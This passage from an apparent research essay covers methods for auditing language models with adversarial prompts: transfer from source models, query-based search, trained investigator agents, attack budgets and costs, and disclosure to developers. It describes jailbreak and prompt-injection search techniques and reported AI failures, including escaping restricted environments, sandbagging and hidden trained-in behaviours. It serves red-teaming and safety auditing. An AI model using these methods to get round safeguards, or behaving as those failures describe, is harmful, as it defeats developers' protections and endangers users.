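The same thing can happen with languages. If the source knows little Welsh, it may answer almost any Welsh prompt in English. An auditor looking for prompts that make a model switch languages would find thousands, but those prompts wouldn't show whether a target that speaks Welsh well does the same. If the worry is that the target gives dangerous medical advice in fluent Welsh, the source can't produce that output. The source also can't reveal facts it never learned. A target that memorised someone's home address in training might reveal it, but no search on a source that never saw the address will find a prompt that draws it out.

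Weak models also write weaker attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models write prompts against other models in more than 600 pairings. Success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, although four early Llama models were harder to break than expected from their scores. The attackers could see the target's answers and try again, so this wasn't a test of transfer. An auditor who has a weak model write prompts against a weak source model would probably do worse, because neither model sees the target's answers.

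Using the most capable open-weight source available reduces this problem, but searching it takes more compute. For some very common failures, the choice of source may hardly matter. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' weaknesses varied a lot by subject, but nearly all models scored badly on a few, including breaking out of a restricted computing environment and dominating other AI agents. Transfer is much more likely to reveal these failures.

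### The model and the product around it

A commercial chatbot's hidden system prompt and filters can stop a prompt that would have worked on the model alone. Suppose the model alone fails on 40 of 100 replayed prompts, and an input filter blocks 90 of the 100, including 36 of those 40. The auditor counts four failures. A resistant model with no filter could give the same count, but the first product would fail on all 40 if its filter were turned off.

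Meade and colleagues largely excluded commercial models because of such hidden parts and the chance of silent patches. They were studying whether strings transfer between models, and a miss on a commercial product can't show whether they do. They also note that several proposed defences filter inputs because optimised strings look so unnatural. Such a filter could block every string in a replay but let readable prompts through, so the misses would be very little evidence about whether readable prompts work.

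A system prompt can also trigger a failure. Some of the models in AuditBench learned their hidden behaviour from documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and they showed it when a system prompt told them they were PRISM-4. An auditor who tested such a model without that line might miss the behaviour. Similarly, a shop's chatbot might mislead customers because of its instructions, and a search on a source model without those instructions would be unlikely to find prompts that expose the problem.

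An auditor usually has to trust that the answers come from the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers mattered most for catching this. When the task was to measure unequal treatment of two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more. The substitution test used small classifiers, so the results may differ for language models. Still, more replays wouldn't help much if the answers are false.

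An auditor deciding whether a particular chatbot is safe to offer to customers should test the product as people use it, and it doesn't matter which part blocked the prompt. But a developer may sell the same model to thousands of companies, each with its own system prompt and filters, so a clean result on one product doesn't show that the others are safe. If the developer also offers the model through an API with fewer filters, replaying the same prompts there gives some idea of how much the product's other parts contribute to blocking them.

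### Published prompts that stop working

Prompts also lose their value when developers see them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers now commonly test defences on fixed collections of prompts that worked on an earlier model when they were published. A developer can block those exact prompts with a filter or train a new model to refuse them, and may train it to do so by accident if the collection ends up in the training data.

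Suppose 100 published prompts worked on a target 40% of the time, as did 100 unpublished prompts from the same search. The developer then trains against the published set. On the next version, the published prompts work 5% of the time and the unpublished ones 35%. The success rate has fallen by 35 percentage points for the published prompts, but by only five for an attacker with new ones.

A target can seem to have improved even when it hasn't changed, because prompts chosen for having worked once will often fail when repeated. The auditor should rerun the prompts on the old version to get a fair starting success rate before testing the new one.

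To keep the prompts current, the auditor can run the search again before each audit and test the new prompts alongside the old. If the new ones work much more often, the developer has probably dealt with the old prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The new prompts might also be stronger, so the auditor should run both sets on an open-weight model whose weights haven't changed. If both sets do equally well there, a difference in prompt strength is less likely to explain the gap on the target.

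Renewing the prompts costs little with some methods. Hofer and colleagues needed 1.5 GPU-hours for each single-task search, so 100 searches would cost about $300 at the earlier price of $2 an hour, though not all of them would succeed. Repeating a public contest with $171,800 in prizes would cost far more. Every replay also sends the new prompts to the developer, so the auditor should keep some back for the next version unless the developer has agreed not to train on them.

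New prompts from an old method may still share a pattern that the developer has learned to block, so the auditor should sometimes change the method too. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero.

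## Combining transfer with queries to the target and deeper access

An auditor with only API access can still search the target model. In query-based search, the auditor sends a prompt, scores the response, changes the prompt, and keeps the change if the score improves. The availability of this method is the main objection to the claim by Jones and colleagues that transfer is "critical" when access is restricted. Because the search adapts to the target, it can find failures that no source model shares.

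### Searching through the target's responses

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of combining transfer with queries to the target. GCG needs gradients only to shortlist token changes, so Hayase and colleagues used a source model to make the shortlist instead. In each round, they scored 8,192 possible changes on Mistral 7B, an open model, and sent the best 32 to the target, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text. They then used the target's token probabilities to choose which prompts to develop further.

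The search tried to make the target output 574 harmful strings word for word. It succeeded on 79.6% of them for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents, and the whole experiment cost $80. In four pairings of open models, transfer alone, which replayed GCG prompts without further search, never produced the exact string. When the search could also query the target, it succeeded on 38.8% of strings using a 13-billion-weight Vicuna model to guide attacks on the 7-billion-weight version.

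Mistral 7B had no refusal training, so it would have been a poor source for prompts that have to overcome refusals. Here the search used it only to choose which changes to test on the target. The search can also work without a source model. On Vicuna 7B, a version that tried random token changes needed fewer queries than the original GCG, which uses gradients.

These results favor query-based search in two ways. First, requiring an exact string is a stricter test of transfer than most audits would use. Prompts found using GPT-2, for example, drew toxic text from GPT-3 far more often than they drew the exact comment. Second, the search started from a prompt that repeated the wanted string, and for 28% of the strings that prompt was enough by itself. From random starting prompts, the search succeeded on only two of the first 20. Hayase and colleagues were therefore partly measuring how readily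 the target repeats text from its prompt.

The method also needs token probabilities. In March 2024, OpenAI changed its API so that reading them took many more queries. An auditor who sees only text has to rely on a judge's score, which gives much less guidance when every answer is a flat refusal.

### Models trained to find failures

An auditor can also train one model to search another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, used the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as an investigator. The investigator writes the user's next message, the target answers, and a program or another model scores the result. Training makes the investigator more likely to write high-scoring messages.

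The investigators looked for three failures: abandoning a correct answer when the user wrongly objects, forgetting a preference the user mentioned earlier, and producing harmful text. With a few thousand queries, they succeeded on 45%, 19% and 77% of test cases respectively, averaged over five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. These averages use the better of two training methods for each target, so an auditor who had to pick one method in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

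Fixed tests from an older benchmark almost never made four of the five targets abandon a correct answer, while the investigators succeeded 21% to 52% of the time on the same four. But for forgotten preferences, the fixed tests had an average success rate of 25%, compared with 19% for the investigators. The fixed tests did better on the three smaller targets and worse on the two larger ones. This failure had only 20 test conversations, so neither result is very precise.

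The investigators also tended to settle on a single pattern of message, so hundreds of hits might all show the same failure, such as giving in to an angry user. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), which trains investigators for several kinds of failure, warns that the investigators may learn to exploit the model that checks their results.

Training isn't always necessary. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four off-the-shelf reasoning models converse with nine targets, and describe the approach as cheap enough for non-experts.

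An auditor can transfer the investigator itself by training it on an open model and then running it on the target. The thousands of training queries then never reach the target's developer. Huang and colleagues tested this between model families. The investigator trained on Llama 3.1 8B transferred best and the one trained on Mistral 7B worst, although the latter had done best on its own target. With only three investigators this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the contest results in which prompts that beat resistant models transferred most widely.

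### What a hit costs

Recent experiments suggest that query-based search can be fast. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Common prompt injections changed none of its correct answers in 10,240 tests. But a search that edited words and kept the edits that moved the probabilities changed the answer for 58 of 180 inputs, and 2,000 queries took about two minutes.

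If every search had used 2,000 queries, each success would have taken about 6,200 queries on average. Replaying prompts takes 20 queries per hit at a 5% hit rate and 50 at a 2% rate. But this comparison favors replay, because a search has to succeed on an input chosen in advance, while a replay counts any hit in the batch. The failed injections also came from common attack strategies instead of a search on a source model, so they are better evidence about ready-made lists than about transfer.

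*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gives dollar costs for both searching for attack prompts and transferring them. An AI coding agent repeatedly rewrote a program that generates attack prompts, keeping the versions that scored better. On GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the search found 258 successful prompts for $74.78, or 29 cents each. Replaying a selected set of 200 prompts on other models then cost $1 to $3 per model.

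| Prompts found on | Replayed on | Success rate | Approximate cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and o4-mini | Grok 4 | 44.5% | 1 to 3 cents |
| GPT-5.4 and o4-mini | GPT-5.2 | 8.5% | 6 to 18 cents |
| Four less resistant models | Grok 4 | 21.0% | 2 to 7 cents |
| Four less resistant models | GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 17 to 50 cents |

Replay usually costs less than the 29 cents per discovery, but prompts from easy sources may be no cheaper on a resistant target. The original search also costs money, which an auditor testing ten models can spread over all of them. An auditor testing only one model may as well search it directly.

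The reply to the objection is therefore that transfer uses fewer queries, which may be more limited than money, and hides the search from the developer. Transfer can also provide starting points for query-based search. In experiments on image classifiers, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) tried three ways of combining the two methods and found that only one was generally useful. It started the search from transferred inputs that had failed, which significantly reduced the number of queries. If the same holds for prompts, those that fail to transfer are still worth keeping as starting points.

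Transfer is still not critical for an auditor who can query the target freely and see token probabilities. It matters more to an auditor who has a tight query limit or whose account might be suspended after thousands of failed attacks.

### A budget of 1,000 queries

Suppose an auditor can send the target 1,000 queries. At the earlier price of $10 per million output tokens and 500 tokens per answer, they cost only $5, so the limit probably comes from the developer or the time available. The auditor has 400 prompts from searches on several source models, and one search can supply many of them. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) reports that replaying every prompt collected during a search worked much better than replaying only the one that scored best on the source. Part of that improvement comes from having more tries, but the extra prompts require no extra searching.

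The auditor begins by replaying each prompt once. With a 5% hit rate, 20 work. Repeating each of those ten times takes 200 queries and leaves 400 for adapting prompts that nearly worked, such as those where the target began to comply or gave only part of what the auditor wanted.

Ten repeats is a reasonable number. When Gautam and colleagues reran prompts on the models they came from, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. A prompt that works 29% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing all ten tries, compared with 36% for three tries. Ten tries still give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

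The auditor can also save queries by checking the 20 flagged answers by hand before repeating any prompts. If four of them are false alarms, this avoids 40 repeat queries.

The 400 queries for near misses could cover 40 prompts with ten variants each, or 20 prompts with 20 variants each. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 attempts per goal added very little on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, while more resistant models needed more attempts. This favours spreading the queries over more near misses if the target is weak, and trying more variants of each if it is resistant.

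The hit rate itself can force a different split:

| Hit rate in the replay | Hits | Queries for ten repeats each | Left for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 40 | 560 |
| 5% | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| 15% | 60 | 600 | 0 |
| 40% | 160 | 1,600 | None, and 1,000 over budget |

At a 40% hit rate, the auditor could stop repeating a prompt as soon as it works again. If each prompt works 29% of the time, this takes about 3.3 tries on average, or around 530 queries for 160 hits. The auditor would confirm nearly all the hits but learn little about how often each prompt works.

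If the first 150 prompts all miss, the hit rate is probably below 2%, and the remaining 250 replays may be better used for search. But the auditor should look at the misses first. If they are all plain refusals and the API gives no token probabilities, the search has almost no way to tell which prompts are closer to working, and prompts from a different source model might work better. Fixed sets of prompts can fail completely on some targets. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the research group FAR.AI ran roughly 1,500 combinations of mostly public attacks on four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them all, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed on many.

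The auditor can also adjust the split during the replay. The trial-and-error method of Shukla and colleagues does this with templates, because testing each of 100 templates on 1,000 requests would take around 100,000 queries. An auditor with prompts from five sources could replay 20 from each, then concentrate on the sources that produce hits. This finds more failures, but the hit rate is then no longer a reliable estimate for the original 400 prompts. An auditor who wants to report an upper bound after finding no failures should fix the set in advance and replay all of it.

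The basic split also includes no baseline. To report a gain, an auditor would have to send each of the 20 plain requests ten times, which would use half of the queries meant for near misses.

Dividing the search queries between two methods may also help. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, ran four automated testing services on 46 scenarios in realistic applications and used software to check whether each attack had actually broken the rules. Each service succeeded 21.0% to 25.4% of the time, but together they broke 18 scenarios, or 39%. A second method can therefore find failures that the first one misses, though the four services combined also had more attempts than any single one.

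### When the developer has the weights

A developer that lacks the compute for a full search on its largest model has better options than an outsider. It can search a smaller model from the same family, test the resulting prompts on the large model, and continue optimising them there for a few steps.

At the rates calculated earlier, a 500-step search for one request takes 40 minutes of GPU time on a 7-billion-weight model and 95 hours on a trillion-weight one. If the developer runs all 500 steps on the small model and then needs only 50 on the large one, the total is about 10 hours, a saving of almost 90%. If 50 steps aren't enough, the developer can continue to 500 and has lost only the 40 minutes. The small search therefore saves time on average if it lets even 1% of the large searches finish after 50 steps, provided that starting from the small model's prompt is no worse than starting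 from random tokens.

The gamble is less attractive when the two models are close in size. Searching a 13-billion-weight model takes about 39% as much computation as searching a 33-billion-weight one, so about 43% of the searches would have to finish early to offset that. But siblings of similar size may also be better substitutes for the target. Hayase and colleagues tested this within the Vicuna family by replacing the target's gradients with a sibling's and testing the candidates on the target. The 13-billion-weight model's gradients worked almost as well as the 33-billion-weight model's own, while the 7-billion-weight model's gradients worked poorly for both larger models.

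Using the sibling only for gradients saves almost no computing, so the developer also has to use it to screen out most candidates. If the developer scores 8,192 candidates on a 7-billion-weight sibling and tests 32 of them on a trillion-weight target, each step takes a little under a fifth of the computing needed to test 512 candidates on the target. With a 70-billion-weight target, the same settings would take more computing than the ordinary search, because scoring 8,192 candidates on the sibling takes so much. The developer would have to score far fewer on the sibling to save any computing.

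These savings are calculated, and the available measurements cover only parts of the routine. Shukla and colleagues found that template prompts from a smaller model transferred well, while Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG prompts transferred poorly. Both results come from replaying the prompts on the target without searching further. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* measured the benefit of continuing the search, but only on image classifiers.

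Auditors can also save compute by developing the search algorithm on small models and running only the finished version on the large one. In *Claudini*, AI agents developed algorithms on unrelated models, then used them against a 70-billion-weight Meta model hardened against prompt injection. The algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method. This approach still requires running the final search on the large model, but avoids testing all the failed designs there.

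A developer could settle this for its own models by running the search on the large model for ten requests, once from random tokens and once from the sibling's prompts, and comparing the number of steps needed. At 95 hours per full search, the 20 searches would take at most 1,900 GPU-hours, or $3,800 at the earlier price, plus a few hours for the sibling.

### What deeper access adds

Transfer and query-based search both require the auditor to define failure in advance. Training data and a model's internals can suggest failures the auditor hadn't thought of. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent tried to work out what was wrong with a model without being told what to look for. It could chat with the model, analyze data and use tools to study the model's internals. It succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of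 many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

The auditing agent still fails more than half the time, even with far more access than most outsiders get. Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools helped mainly on easier targets, and that tools which produced accurate evidence often didn't improve the agent's conclusions. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tools enough. More access therefore won't help an auditor much unless they have the time and skill to follow up on the evidence.

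Access to internals could also make the replay more informative. An auditor could measure how far each prompt pushes the target away from refusing, as Ball and colleagues did with their models. The auditor could then rank 380 failed prompts whose refusals look identical, and use the remaining queries on the ones that came closest to working. Permission to fine-tune the target would help expose sandbagging.

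### Telling several developers

A prompt that works on several developers' models is a problem for all of them, including the developer of the source model. The prompts that Gautam and colleagues found on two OpenAI models also worked more than 40% of the time on models from xAI, Moonshot, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The team shared its findings on the leading models with the affected companies before publication.

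To find out which other developers to warn, the auditor has to test the confirmed prompts on more models. Testing 20 prompts ten times each on five other models takes another 1,000 queries. Testing each prompt three times would take only 300, but a prompt that works 30% of the time would fail all three tries about a third of the time, and that model's developer might then get no warning.

It makes sense to tell all the affected developers at once and agree on one publication date, because if one company announces a fix early, attackers may work out the weakness and use it on the other companies' models. Confidentiality terms can prevent this, since a tester with early access to an unreleased model may not be free to tell a competitor what that model did. An auditor who found the prompt on an open model before the test began can at least report that result to the open model's developer without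 mentioning the unreleased model.

A common date doesn't solve the problem for open-weight models. A developer can release a safer version, but people will keep running copies they have already downloaded, so a published prompt may work on those for years. The auditor can publish the success rates, the kind of failure and a general description of the method, and give the prompts only to the developers and to researchers who need to check the result.
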